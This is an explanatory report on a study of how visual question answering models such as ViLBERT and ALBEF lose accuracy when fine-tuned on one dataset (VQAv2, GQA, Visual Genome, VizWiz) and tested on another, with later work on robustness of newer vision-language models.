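# Aishwarya Agrawal and Colleagues on Testing Visual Question Answering Across Datasets

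## Visual question answering and the question the study asked

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a free-form question about an image in words. For example, given a photograph of a street and the question "What is the color of the hydrant?", a system should reply "orange". Other questions about the same photograph might require counting, reading a sign, or some common sense. Antol, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the task in this open form and released a dataset of about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images. They pointed out that most answers are only a few words long, so a program can score them automatically, which is much harder with image captions.

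Scores rose quickly after that. In the conference talk on *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, the study this report covers, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2023) listed the best results as of March 2023 on VQAv2, the most commonly used VQA dataset. Google's PaLI scored 84.3%, followed by BEiT-3 (84.0%) and Flamingo (82.0%). People answering questions from the 2015 dataset had scored 83.30%, according to the extended version of *VQA*. The two datasets differ, so this comparison is loose, but the scores could have made the problem look nearly solved.

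All of these model scores come from in-distribution tests, in which the model answers unseen questions from the same dataset as its training questions. The same kind of annotator wrote both sets of questions, under the same instructions and about the same kind of photograph. The same answers also tend to be common in both sets, and a model can exploit these similarities.

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed how far such exploitation could go on the 2015 dataset. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those starting with "How many". For questions starting with "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest or looking at the image had an accuracy of 87%, because annotators saw the image while writing and mostly asked about things that were in it. The answer prior is how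 common each answer is for a type of question. A model that has only memorised the answer priors can do quite well on an in-distribution test, but it will fail wherever the priors are different.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, the first version of the study, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) mainly asked whether models learn to solve the task or learn to solve the datasets. For their main kind of out-of-distribution test, they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, with no adaptation in between. They reasoned that if the model had learned the general skill of answering questions about images, its accuracy should fall only a little when the dataset changed. They also asked whether models that write their own answers perform better in these tests than models that choose from a list, whether earlier training on images and captions helps,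 and whether the usual automatic scoring is suitable for this kind of test.

### Who did the work

Five of the study's seven authors worked at DeepMind, while Emanuele Bugliarello was at the University of Copenhagen and Phil Blunsom at the University of Oxford. Aishwarya Agrawal initiated and designed the project and ran some of the experiments. She shares first authorship with Ivana Kajić, Bugliarello and Aida Nematzadeh, and senior authorship with Nematzadeh. Kajić was responsible for the technical infrastructure behind the team's own version of one of the two models, and Bugliarello ran the experiments on the other. Elnaz Davoodi and Bugliarello prepared the data, Anita Gergely led the human evaluation of the models' answers, and Blunsom advised.

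Agrawal had helped create the task as one of three equal first authors of the 2015 work. She is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal. According to *Aishwarya Agrawal*, her profile page at Mila, Quebec's AI institute, she also works one day a week at DeepMind, where she was full time from August 2019 to December 2020.

The team posted the first version on 24 May 2022. In the revision of 1 April 2023, they changed "Rethinking" in the title to "Reassessing", making it *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*. They published the paper in May 2023 in the *Findings* volume of EACL, a computational linguistics conference held that year in Dubrovnik.

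### The four datasets

The study's argument depends on the datasets being different but posing the same task. They differ considerably, and not only in their images. The table below gives the number of questions and images in each full dataset, and its last column gives the share of answers that are a single word.

| Dataset | Who or what produced the questions | Images | Questions | Reference answers per question | One-word answers |
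| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQAv2 | Crowd workers | 265,000 | 1.1 million | 10 | 89% |
| GQA | Software filling in templates | 113,000 | 22 million | 1 | 81% |
| Visual Genome | Crowd workers | 108,000 | 1.7 million | 1 | 57% |
| VizWiz | Visually impaired people using a phone app | 31,000 | 31,000 | 10 | 67% |

A reference answer is an answer stored with the question and used for scoring.

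**VQAv2** is Goyal and colleagues' attempt to repair the 2015 dataset. Crowd workers had written the original questions, with instructions to stump a "smart robot" with something any human could easily answer from the picture. But a model could guess answers from the opening words of a question. For example, the answer to questions starting with "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. Making all answers equally common across the dataset would not have removed this bias, because the answers had to vary for the same question. So Goyal and colleagues took each question with its image and answer, showed a worker 24 similar images, and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen image. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both images, so it must get at least one wrong.

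This worked only in part, because the workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions. Few photographs, for example, show a banana that isn't yellow. But the entropy of the answers within a question type, a measure of how hard they are to guess, rose by 56% on average. Goyal and colleagues count about 200,000 images, all from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, while Agrawal and colleagues report 265,000.

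**GQA** uses software instead of people to write its questions. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, started from scene graphs, which are structured descriptions of an image that list its objects, their properties and the relations between them. Their software went through each graph and filled in one of 524 question patterns. Some of the resulting questions are simple, such as "What is the large container made of?", with the answer "cardboard". Others take several steps. To say whether any fruit lies to the left of the tray under the cup, for example, a model must first identify that tray. Because the structure of every question is known, Hudson and Manning could also reduce the share of overly common answers in each group of questions. Agrawal and colleagues used this balanced part of GQA, which they say has 1.5 million questions, while Hudson and Manning give 1.7 million. GQA asks for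 more multi-step reasoning than the other datasets do, but it has no counting questions.

The scene graphs behind GQA come from **Visual Genome**, which also has its own questions. The paper *Visual Genome* (2016) describes how crowd workers wrote both the questions and the answers, sometimes about the whole image and sometimes about a marked region. Every question had to start with who, what, where, when, why, how or which, which ruled out the yes/no questions that are very common in VQAv2. The creators also wanted longer answers than those in earlier datasets, and apparently got them, judging by the 57% in the table. A model trained on Visual Genome has therefore never had to answer "yes" or "no", and it may have learned to answer "on table" where another dataset expects "table".

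The questions in **VizWiz** came from people who wanted to know the answers, whereas those in the other three datasets were created for the dataset. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, built it from a phone app that let blind people take a picture, record a spoken question about it and get an answer from a remote helper. Users asked what kind of soup was in a can, or whom a letter was for. About 21% of the questions require reading text in the image. After removing material that might identify or embarrass someone, Gurari and colleagues kept 31,173 questions and collected ten new answers to each from sighted crowd workers.

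The photographers could not check their own pictures, so many are blurred or dark, or miss the object altogether. Crowd workers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable. The correct response to these is "unanswerable", which a model trained on one of the other datasets has had no reason to learn. These features make VizWiz the closest of the four datasets to real use, but they also make its scores harder to interpret, because a low score can come from bad photographs and an unfamiliar convention as well as from a lack of skill.

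### How an answer gets its score

All four datasets use exact-match scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if its text equals a reference answer after light clean-up. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the clean-up for VQAv2 converts capitals to lower case and number words to digits, and removes articles and most punctuation. "The dog" therefore matches "dog", but "puppy" still does not match "dog". The study uses human raters to examine how often this scoring rejects good answers.

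On VQAv2 and VizWiz, with their ten reference answers per question, annotators often disagree, so the rule gives partial credit. If *n* of the ten annotators gave the model's answer, its score is

accuracy = min(1, 0.3 × *n*).

One matching annotator gives an answer a score of 0.3, and three give it 0.9. Four would give 1.2, which the rule caps at 1. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, give a real example in which the picture shows vegetables and the question asks how someone is cutting them. Four annotators wrote "diced", two wrote "cubed", two "squares" and one "with knife". A model that answers "diced" scores 100%, "cubed" scores 60% and "with knife" 30%.

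Many papers, including the 2015 work, give the rule as min(1, *n*/3), under which three matching annotators are enough for full marks. This looks inconsistent with the formula above, but a footnote in the 2015 work explains the difference. The official program leaves out one annotator at a time, computes the score from the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. This is meant to make the scores consistent with the human scores, presumably because a person's answer can only be compared with those of the nine others.

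If three annotators gave an answer, seven of the ten rounds leave out someone other than those three, so all three matches remain and the score is 1. The other three rounds each leave out one of the matches, so the score is 2/3. The average is (7 × 1 + 3 × 2/3)/10 = 0.9. A single match averages (9 × 1/3 + 1 × 0)/10 = 0.3. With four matches, at least three always remain, so the score is 1. The two formulas therefore describe the same procedure before and after averaging.

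GQA and Visual Genome have only one reference answer per question, so a model's answer scores either 1 or 0. The creators of both datasets had proposed a more lenient measure that gives credit if the right answer is among a model's five best guesses. Agrawal and colleagues counted only the first guess, partly to stay close to the other two datasets and partly because five guesses are of little use to someone like a blind person asking about a label.

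A score of 50% on VizWiz is therefore not equivalent to 50% on GQA. A sounder comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training set. The study measures the drop in performance this way, for example by comparing how well models trained on GQA and on VQAv2 answer the same GQA test questions.

### The models and the experiments

Agrawal and colleagues tested two models, ViLBERT from 2019 and ALBEF from 2021. Both are Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and both process the text and the image separately before combining them. For ViLBERT, a separate object detector first picks out regions of the image that seem to contain something, and the model processes only those regions. ALBEF cuts the image into small patches and processes them with a component trained along with the rest of the model.

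Each model goes through two stages of training. The first is multimodal pretraining on captioned images, about 3 million image-caption pairs for ViLBERT and up to 15 million for ALBEF. The second is fine-tuning, which is further training on the questions and answers of one dataset. To see what pretraining contributes, the team also ran both models without it.

They also built each model in two versions. A classification model (the study calls it "discriminative") picks its answer from a fixed list of the most frequent answers in the fine-tuning data. The list has 3,129 entries for VQAv2 and 1,533 for GQA, and the model cannot give an answer that isn't on it. A generative model writes its answer piece by piece and can in principle produce any phrase. ViLBERT's creators had treated VQA as classification and ALBEF's had used generation, so the team added the missing version of each.

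Each time, the team fine-tuned a model on the training part of one dataset and tested it on the validation parts of all four, which gave one in-distribution result and three out-of-distribution results. They used validation questions because the answers to some of the official test questions are secret and they wanted to examine individual mistakes. Visual Genome has no official split, so they divided it at random, 60% for training and 40% for testing, with no image in both parts. The total given in the talk is 128 experiments, which matches two models, each in two versions, with and without pretraining, on sixteen pairs of training and test datasets. For a separate check, the team used a fifth dataset, VQA-CP, which rearranges VQAv2 so that the answer priors differ between training and test.

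Both models are old and very small by current standards. ViLBERT has 240 million parameters and ALBEF has 450 million. Neither was a leading model even when the study came out, and the study did not test PaLI, BEiT-3 or Flamingo, whose scores make the puzzle so striking. Agrawal and colleagues list the small scale of the pretraining as a limitation and leave models trained on billions of image-text pairs to later work.

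## Training on one dataset and testing on another

*Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* gives exact scores for all sixteen pairs of training and test datasets for one model, the generative version of ALBEF with the most pretraining. In the table below, the scores in each column are for the same test questions, and only the fine-tuning dataset changes. In-distribution scores are in bold.

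| Fine-tuned on | Score on VQAv2 (%) | Score on GQA (%) | Score on Visual Genome (%) | Score on VizWiz (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQAv2 | **72.1** | 50.1 | 39.2 | 19.8 |
| GQA | 50.3 | **64.2** | 22.8 | 12.5 |
| Visual Genome | 33.4 | 23.6 | **44.5** | 12.2 |
| VizWiz | 34.4 | 22.8 | 9.1 | **47.1** |

On VQAv2 questions, the model scores 72.1% after fine-tuning on VQAv2, but 50.3% after fine-tuning on GQA, 33.4% after Visual Genome and 34.4% after VizWiz. Across all twelve out-of-distribution results, the average drop is 29.5 points and the smallest is 5.3 points, for the model fine-tuned on VQAv2 and tested on Visual Genome. Agrawal and colleagues considered even the smallest drop relatively large. They had expected scores to fall somewhat, but were surprised by how much they fell because pretrained models were doing so well on the usual tests.

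VQAv2 is the best of the four datasets to train on. On each of the other three test sets, the model fine-tuned on VQAv2 comes closest to the in-distribution score. Size doesn't explain this, because Visual Genome has about twice as many training questions. The team conjectured that VQAv2 is the most diverse of the datasets, partly because the models fine-tuned on the other datasets all get their best out-of-distribution scores on its test set. But those scores could be due to the scoring method, since an answer to a VQAv2 question can match any of ten reference answers.

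They also wrote that the largest drops occur on VizWiz. This is true if we compare the best model trained on another dataset for each test set, which loses 27.3 points on VizWiz, 21.8 on VQAv2, 14.1 on GQA and 5.3 on Visual Genome. But the largest drop in the table is 41.4 points, for the model trained on VizWiz and tested on GQA, and the average drop on VizWiz (32.3 points) is about the same as on VQAv2 (32.7) and GQA (32.1). VizWiz does stand out in relative terms, since models trained on other datasets keep on average only 32% of the in-distribution accuracy there, compared with half or slightly more on the other test sets.

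VizWiz is also a poor dataset to learn from, for reasons largely unrelated to understanding images. Its training set has only 20,523 questions, while each of the others has more than 440,000. And because so many VizWiz questions are unanswerable, models trained on it learn to label answerable questions that way too. After fine-tuning on VizWiz, ViLBERT answered "unanswerable" or "unsuitable" to 35% of VQAv2 questions, 39% of GQA questions and 65% of Visual Genome questions, all of which should have a proper answer.

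### Different answers as an explanation

One mundane explanation for the drops is that the datasets have different answers. A model fine-tuned on Visual Genome, which has no yes/no questions, will fail on such questions in other datasets however well it understands the image. To check this, Agrawal and colleagues recalculated the scores using only test questions whose answers are frequent in both fine-tuning datasets. They applied the same restriction to generative models, which are unlikely to produce answers that were rare or absent in their training data.

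The table below gives the drop in points on all questions, then the drop on questions with shared answers. The drops come from unrounded scores.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on VQAv2 | Tested on GQA | Tested on Visual Genome | Tested on VizWiz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQAv2 | – | 14.1 → 14.1 | 5.3 → 5.4 | 27.3 → 23.9 |
| GQA | 21.8 → 15.1 | – | 21.8 → 14.3 | 34.6 → 30.4 |
| Visual Genome | 38.7 → 9.6 | 40.6 → 18.4 | – | 34.9 → 28.4 |
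| VizWiz | 37.7 → 35.0 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 35.4 → 45.1 | – |

The explanation is largely right for models trained on Visual Genome. When yes/no questions are removed, their drop on VQAv2 shrinks from 38.7 to 9.6 points, mostly because their own score rises from 33.4% to 55.6%. The rest of the change comes from the VQAv2 model's score falling from 72.1% to 65.2%, presumably because yes/no questions are easier than average.

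In most other cases, the restriction reduces the drop much less. A model trained on GQA and tested on VQAv2 still loses 15.1 points, and the drop from VQAv2 to GQA doesn't change. The drop from VizWiz to Visual Genome grows, because the restriction removes many rare answers that the Visual Genome model also gets wrong. That model's score rises by almost 22 points, while the VizWiz model's rises by only 12. The average drop over all twelve pairs falls from 29.5 to 23.2 points, about four fifths of its original size.

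But an answer can be frequent enough to count as shared and still be much rarer in one dataset than in the other. The team tested whether models lost the most accuracy on answers that were rarer in their own training data. For each shared answer, they multiplied the drop in accuracy by the number of test questions with that answer. They ranked the answers once by this figure and once by the difference in frequency between the two training sets, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

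For generative ALBEF, the correlations range from 0.13 (Visual Genome to VizWiz) to 0.55 (VizWiz to GQA). All are statistically significant, so rarity probably plays some part, but even 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the ranks. The method may also inflate the correlations, because an answer that is common in the test questions gets a large weight and is usually common in the training part of the same dataset too. Both figures then rise together, even if rarity has no effect.

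### What the models got wrong

To look for other causes, the team examined failures by hand. They sampled the failures at random from the 30 answers that contributed most to each drop, again using only answers that both datasets contain. Their examples come from the classification version of ViLBERT, and they also examined generative ALBEF.

One cause was weak spatial and logical reasoning. Models trained on other datasets lost the most accuracy on GQA questions with the answers "yes", "no", "left", "right", "top" and "bottom". When the answer was "no", the VQAv2 model was 24 points less accurate than the GQA model. GQA questions include "Are there both bison and zebras in the image?" and one about whether the cheese is to the right or the left of the empty plate. VQAv2 questions with the same answers are simpler, such as "Is the TV turned on?"

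Models also relied on answer priors. The Visual Genome model sometimes answered "helmet" when asked in VQAv2 what a bareheaded skateboarder was wearing to protect his head. The answer "0" contributed the most to this model's drop on VQAv2, and "nothing" was also among the top five for most versions. Presumably Visual Genome's annotators mostly asked about things they could see, so a model trained on their questions rarely had to answer that something was absent. The VQAv2 model often answered "2" to Visual Genome questions when the right answer was "1".

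The third cause was overfitting to the wording of questions, which Agrawal and colleagues believed nobody had reported before. In GQA, questions with the answer "dog" or "cat" are mostly worded "What animal ...?" or "What kind of animal ...?", while Visual Genome has questions like "Who is holding the Frisbee?" or "What is on the leash?" The GQA model's accuracy was 47 points lower for "dog" and 43 points lower for "cat" on Visual Genome than on GQA. For "chair", the VQAv2 model's accuracy fell from 48% on VQAv2, where the question is usually what someone is sitting on, to 38% on GQA, where it is "What kind of furniture is ...?" Sometimes the answer was of the wrong type, as when the Visual Genome model answered "woman" to a question about whether the person cutting carrots was right-handed or left-handed.

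The evidence for this third cause is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The comparisons for dogs, cats and chairs keep the model fixed and change the test set, so the animals and chairs in the new test set may be harder to recognise. To isolate the effect of wording, the team would have had to reword the same question about the same image. They described overfitting to question formats as a conjecture.

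These causes don't explain all the failures. The GQA model did badly on colour questions as simple as "What is the main color of the strawberry?", and the team couldn't explain why. In other cases, exact-match scoring rejected correct answers.

### From lower accuracy to "learning the dataset"

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that even pretrained models mostly learn the dataset used for fine-tuning rather than the task. Their design rules out the objection that the new test set is just harder, because a model fine-tuned on that dataset does much better on the same questions.

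But the datasets also differ in the skills a model can learn from them. A model trained only on simple questions may fail on GQA because its training didn't include multi-step reasoning, which is different from memorising VQAv2. The in-distribution model has also learned which answers are common in the test dataset and what form they should take. The drop therefore reflects both the outside model's missing skills and the in-distribution model's familiarity with the dataset.

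The accuracy a model keeps when tested on another dataset is arguably as informative as the drop. The VQAv2 model keeps 88% of the in-distribution accuracy on Visual Genome and 78% on GQA, so it has probably learned more than its own dataset. But the comparison includes no model that sees only the question, so some of the remaining accuracy could come from priors the datasets share.

The team also listed as a limitation that they had analysed differences in answers, but not in questions or images. Their results allow a partial check, because GQA takes its images from Visual Genome but has different questions. A model may even have seen some of the test images during fine-tuning. The drops between these two datasets are still 21.8 and 40.6 points, or 14.3 and 18.4 with shared answers. Different questions can therefore cause a large drop even when the images are from the same collection. ALBEF's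 pretraining also included captioned images from COCO and Visual Genome, so only VizWiz, of the four datasets, had images of a really new kind.

### Newer models

The same experiment might have ended differently on a model newer than ALBEF. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a Google model with three billion parameters, on VQAv2. They tested the model on VQAv2 and on datasets that differ from it in various ways, both before and after fine-tuning.

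| Test set | Difference from VQAv2 | Before (%) | After (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQAv2 | None | 54.4 | 86.3 |
| IV-VQA | Image lacks an object irrelevant to the question | 64.0 | 94.4 |
| CV-VQA | Image lacks a relevant object, so the answer changes | 44.7 | 69.4 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | New wording | 50.1 | 78.9 |
| VQA-CE | Only questions on which common shortcuts fail | 30.7 | 71.7 |
| AdVQA | Questions that people wrote to fool a model | 30.5 | 49.8 |
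| TextVQA | Requires reading text in the image | 14.9 | 42.1 |
| OK-VQA | Requires outside knowledge | 28.6 | 48.3 |
| VizWiz | Photographs and questions from blind users | 16.8 | 22.9 |

It isn't clear how much of the 63-point difference between VQAv2 and VizWiz is due to VizWiz being harder, because Huang and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on VizWiz. A comparison with ALBEF is more informative, although the two teams used different parts of VizWiz. PaliGemma scores 14 points higher than ALBEF on VQAv2 after fine-tuning on it, but only 3 points higher on VizWiz.

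In a smaller experiment, they fine-tuned PaliGemma on a tenth of GQA's training questions. It scored 65.0% on VQAv2, about 21 points lower than the version fine-tuned on VQAv2. ALBEF dropped 21.8 points on the same pair of datasets, so the newer model was apparently no better at applying what it had learned to another dataset.

However, fine-tuning on VQAv2 raised the score on every test set, and even the small sample of GQA raised the VQAv2 score by more than 10 points. PaliGemma must have learned something useful beyond one dataset. Part of the improvement could just come from learning to give short answers. LLaVA-7B, another model in the experiments, scored 3.3% on VQAv2 before fine-tuning and 72.5% afterwards, and it seems unlikely that fine-tuning taught it to interpret images.

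Huang and colleagues also tried to separate changes in images from changes in questions. They took the model's internal representation *z* of each test example and measured its distance from the VQAv2 training examples as

distance = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)),

where *μ* is the average of the training representations and Σ is their covariance, which describes how much they normally vary in each direction. They did this for the image alone, for the question alone and for both together. Only VizWiz had clearly unusual images, while VizWiz, TextVQA and OK-VQA all had unusual questions. Among the examples that were far from the training data overall, 46% combined an unusual question with an ordinary image, and only 10% had it the other way round. Across the test sets, accuracy fell as distance grew, with a correlation of −0.74 for images and −0.63 for questions. With so few test sets, the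 difference between these two correlations doesn't mean much.

A more basic problem, which Agrawal and colleagues noted, is that "out of distribution" is hard to define for newer models pretrained on massive amounts of data, since the test material may resemble something in that data. One solution is to leave something out of training on purpose. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes this for a vision model and a language model joined by an adapter, a component that translates between them. Both models can have learned what a zebra is, but the combination fails to recognise one if the adapter's training included no zebras.

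### Small changes to the image or the question

Researchers can also avoid the problem by changing an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images sideways by at most 16 pixels. At least one of these shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer for 17%. Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026. They also had a language model rephrase each question ten times for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gave the same answer to every version for 67% of the questions. Some rephrasings may have altered the meaning slightly, which would make the model look less stable than it is.

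Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, distorted images in 133 ways, tested models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and called the models "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Most mild distortions lowered accuracy by a point or less. But light glass blur, which displaces nearby pixels as frosted glass would, lowered accuracy by about 8 points on a general test of image understanding, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. The worst distortions lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

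An average score can hide this kind of instability. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that rewording questions had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four models for pathology images, yet 8–23% of the answers changed. About as many answers must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Answers to simple questions are more stable. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), eight ways of asking for an object's colour all produced the same answer in 82% of cases.

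In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) combined mild damage to the image with typing errors in the question, using questions from VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell only slightly, from 75.6% to 73.0%. But of the questions it had answered correctly with each change on its own, it got 26% wrong under at least one combination. The 26% overstates the problem, because they tested each question with 400 combinations and the model passed more than 99% of these tests. Still, when they reran the failures, about 90% recurred, so most weren't random.

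The study closest to Agrawal and colleagues' point about wording is *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, by Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and then reworded the instructions. Before this training, rewording made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on seven tests. Afterwards, it lowered the average by 2.9 points, and accuracy on one medical test by 6.7. Training with five versions of the instructions reduced the average drop to about 1 point, as one would expect if the model had overfitted to one wording. After the standard training, rewording lowered the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's average by only 1.3 points.

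Agrawal's recent remarks vary in optimism. In a February 2026 interview, AIhub's *From Visual Question Answering to multimodal learning*, she said that basic perception skills "have been mastered" and that results on the VQA dataset had improved by about 25% in ten years. The questions she now considers open include how to make models work across cultures and how to train them with less data. Three months earlier, in a talk abstract published by MS2Discovery (2025), a Canadian research institute, she wrote that models "still fail embarrassingly" at counting objects and understanding spatial relations.

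The two statements are compatible if basic perception includes recognising objects and their colours but not counting. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a similar divide in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Small sideways shifts changed its answers to 31% of counting questions and 23% of questions about spatial relations, but to only 14% of questions about the scene as a whole.

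## Whether model design and pretraining reduce the drop

ViLBERT and ALBEF both lost a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. Agrawal and colleagues compared classification and generative versions of each model, with and without multimodal pretraining, to see whether any version lost less.

### Fixed answer lists

A classification model can only choose answers from its list, so it will get test questions wrong when the right answer isn't on the list. The team calculated the highest score each list allows by assuming that the model picks the right answer whenever the list contains it. The table below shows these limits, with the in-distribution ones in bold.

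| Tested on | Limit with VQAv2 list (%) | Limit with GQA list (%) | Limit with Visual Genome list (%) | Limit with VizWiz list (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQAv2 | **92.9** | 73.5 | 52.7 | 79.4 |
| GQA | 96.7 | **99.9** | 62.4 | 82.5 |
| Visual Genome | 65.1 | 44.8 | **74.2** | 40.9 |
| VizWiz | 43.6 | 36.6 | 32.3 | **86.2** |

A model that picks its answers from a list drawn from VQAv2 can score at most 43.6% on VizWiz. Much of the shortfall is probably due to VizWiz's many unanswerable questions, since "unanswerable" is presumably not on that list. The limit can be low even when the list and the questions come from the same dataset. Visual Genome's answers are so varied that a list of 3,449 of them covers only about three quarters of its questions.

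The team concluded that treating VQA as classification severely limits how well a model can handle new datasets. But the answer lists can't be the main cause of the low scores, because in every setting, classification models scored at least 21.5 points below the limit set by their lists. The VizWiz list, for example, allows up to 82.5% on GQA. Even on the GQA questions whose answers are on both the VizWiz and GQA lists, classification ALBEF scored 22.1% after fine-tuning on VizWiz and 64.9% after fine-tuning on GQA.

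A side experiment supports the same conclusion. The team tested generative ALBEF in two ways, letting it generate answers freely and having it rank a fixed set of candidate answers. Eleven of its twelve out-of-distribution scores differed by less than half a point between the two methods, and the other differed by 1.4 points. Even when it can generate any answer, the model apparently still produces mostly answers it learned in fine-tuning.

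### Generative and classification models

To compare the two kinds of model, the team calculated, for each pair of datasets,

difference = drop of the generative model − drop of the classification model.

A negative result means that the generative model lost less. ALBEF's results were usually negative, and in their conference talk the team answered "Yes, in most cases" when addressing whether generative models are more robust.

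The results for ViLBERT are mixed. The study gives exact scores for both the generative and classification versions only on questions whose answers are frequent in both fine-tuning datasets. On GQA questions with answers shared with VQAv2, the generative version loses 23.0 points and the classification version loses 14.5. The table below shows these scores averaged over all twelve pairs of different datasets.

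| | ALBEF, classification | ALBEF, generative | ViLBERT, classification | ViLBERT, generative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution accuracy (%) | 58.7 | 63.2 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) | 35.0 | 39.9 | 33.6 | 30.5 |
| Drop (points) | 23.7 | 23.2 | 25.6 | 26.0 |
| Pairs in which this version loses less | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Measured this way, the drops are nearly the same. Restricting the test to shared answers may be unfair to generative models, since it removes the questions that only they could answer, but the ranking experiment suggests that they rarely benefit from being able to give other answers.

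The size of the drop is also a questionable measure of robustness, because a model can have a small drop just by doing badly on the dataset it was fine-tuned on. After fine-tuning on VQAv2, generative ALBEF scores 29.0% on the shared VizWiz questions and the classification version scores 26.2%. The generative version still has the larger drop (23.9 points against 16.2), because it is also better when fine-tuned on VizWiz. On unfamiliar datasets, generative ALBEF is more accurate than the classification version in eleven of the twelve pairs of fine-tuning and test datasets, while generative ViLBERT is less accurate than its classification version in eleven of twelve. These are exact-match scores, and human raters reversed the ranking for ViLBERT.

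One possible reason for the contrast between the models is that the part of ALBEF that writes the answers starts as a copy of pretrained components, while the same part of ViLBERT starts untrained and has to learn to write answers from the fine-tuning data alone. The team started it untrained because they found that training was more stable that way.

### Multimodal pretraining

The team repeated the experiments without multimodal pretraining to see what it contributes. The models' text components still started with the weights of BERT, a language model trained only on text, and their image components had already been trained on labelled images.

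Pretraining on images and captions raised accuracy for nearly all pairs of datasets. The largest gains were out of distribution, for ViLBERT fine-tuned on VizWiz and tested on GQA, and for ALBEF fine-tuned on GQA and tested on VQAv2. Pretraining helped least when a model fine-tuned on another dataset was tested on VizWiz, and it made some models fine-tuned on VizWiz worse.

Pretraining on 4 million images raised accuracy by a median of 1.9 points for classification ALBEF and 4.9 for generative ALBEF. Increasing the number of images to 14 million added a median of only 0.1 and 0.6 points, respectively, and some scores fell. Pretraining often raises the in-distribution score too, so a gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce the drop.

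The kind of images may matter more than their number. ALBEF's first 4 million pretraining images include some from the same collections as every dataset except VizWiz, while the next 10 million come from the web. This would explain why the extra images helped so little and why VizWiz benefited least. But ViLBERT did about as well after pretraining on 3 million web images as it did after pretraining on ALBEF's 4 million, which counts against this explanation.

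The team did not test models pretrained on billions of image-text pairs, so these results are weak evidence about how such models would perform. They had some reason to expect more from such models, since large-scale pretraining had made text-only models more robust. However, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports no significant improvement on established benchmarks from increasing the data from 10 to 100 billion examples. Those benchmarks don't involve fine-tuning on one VQA dataset and testing on another, so this finding doesn't show whether pretraining on billions of pairs would shrink the drop.

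### A test with changed answer priors

When a model is tested on another dataset, the images, questions and answers all change. VQA-CP ("VQA under Changing Priors") changes only the answer priors. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made it in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* by redistributing existing VQA questions between training and test.

They first grouped questions that begin with the same words and have the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white", but a dog question with the answer "black" is in a different group. They then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. In the version based on the 2015 dataset, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. They also made sure that nearly all the words in the test questions appear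 in training, so a model can learn what it needs for the test.

A baseline that always gives the most common training answer for each question type scores 32.1% on VQAv2 and 8.8% on the corresponding version of VQA-CP. The model that won the 2016 VQA Challenge drops from 59.7% to 36.3%.

In the later study, the team ran ViLBERT and ALBEF on VQA-CP and compared them with CF-VQA, a method designed to counter language bias. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, describe how it works. A model asked about the colour of bananas will favour "yellow" before looking at the picture. CF-VQA therefore calculates two scores for each answer, one from the question and image together and one from the question alone, with constants in place of everything that depends on the image. It picks the answer with the highest

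final score = score from question and image − score from question alone.

If the bananas are green, the subtraction removes the head start that "yellow" got from the question.

| Model | Images in multimodal pretraining | VQAv2 (%) | VQA-CP (%) | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CF-VQA | None | 63.5 | 53.6 | 9.9 |
| ViLBERT, classification | None | 66.7 | 42.5 | 24.2 |
| ViLBERT, classification | 3 million | 67.0 | 42.9 | 24.1 |
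| ALBEF, classification | None | 64.0 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
| ALBEF, classification | 4 million | 70.0 | 44.4 | 25.6 |
| ALBEF, classification | 14 million | 70.3 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| ALBEF, generative | None | 61.4 | 36.6 | 24.8 |
| ALBEF, generative | 4 million | 71.0 | 49.2 | 21.8 |
| ALBEF, generative | 14 million | 72.1 | 49.6 | 22.5 |

The study prints CF-VQA's two scores the wrong way round, and the table above follows the order in Niu and colleagues' own results.

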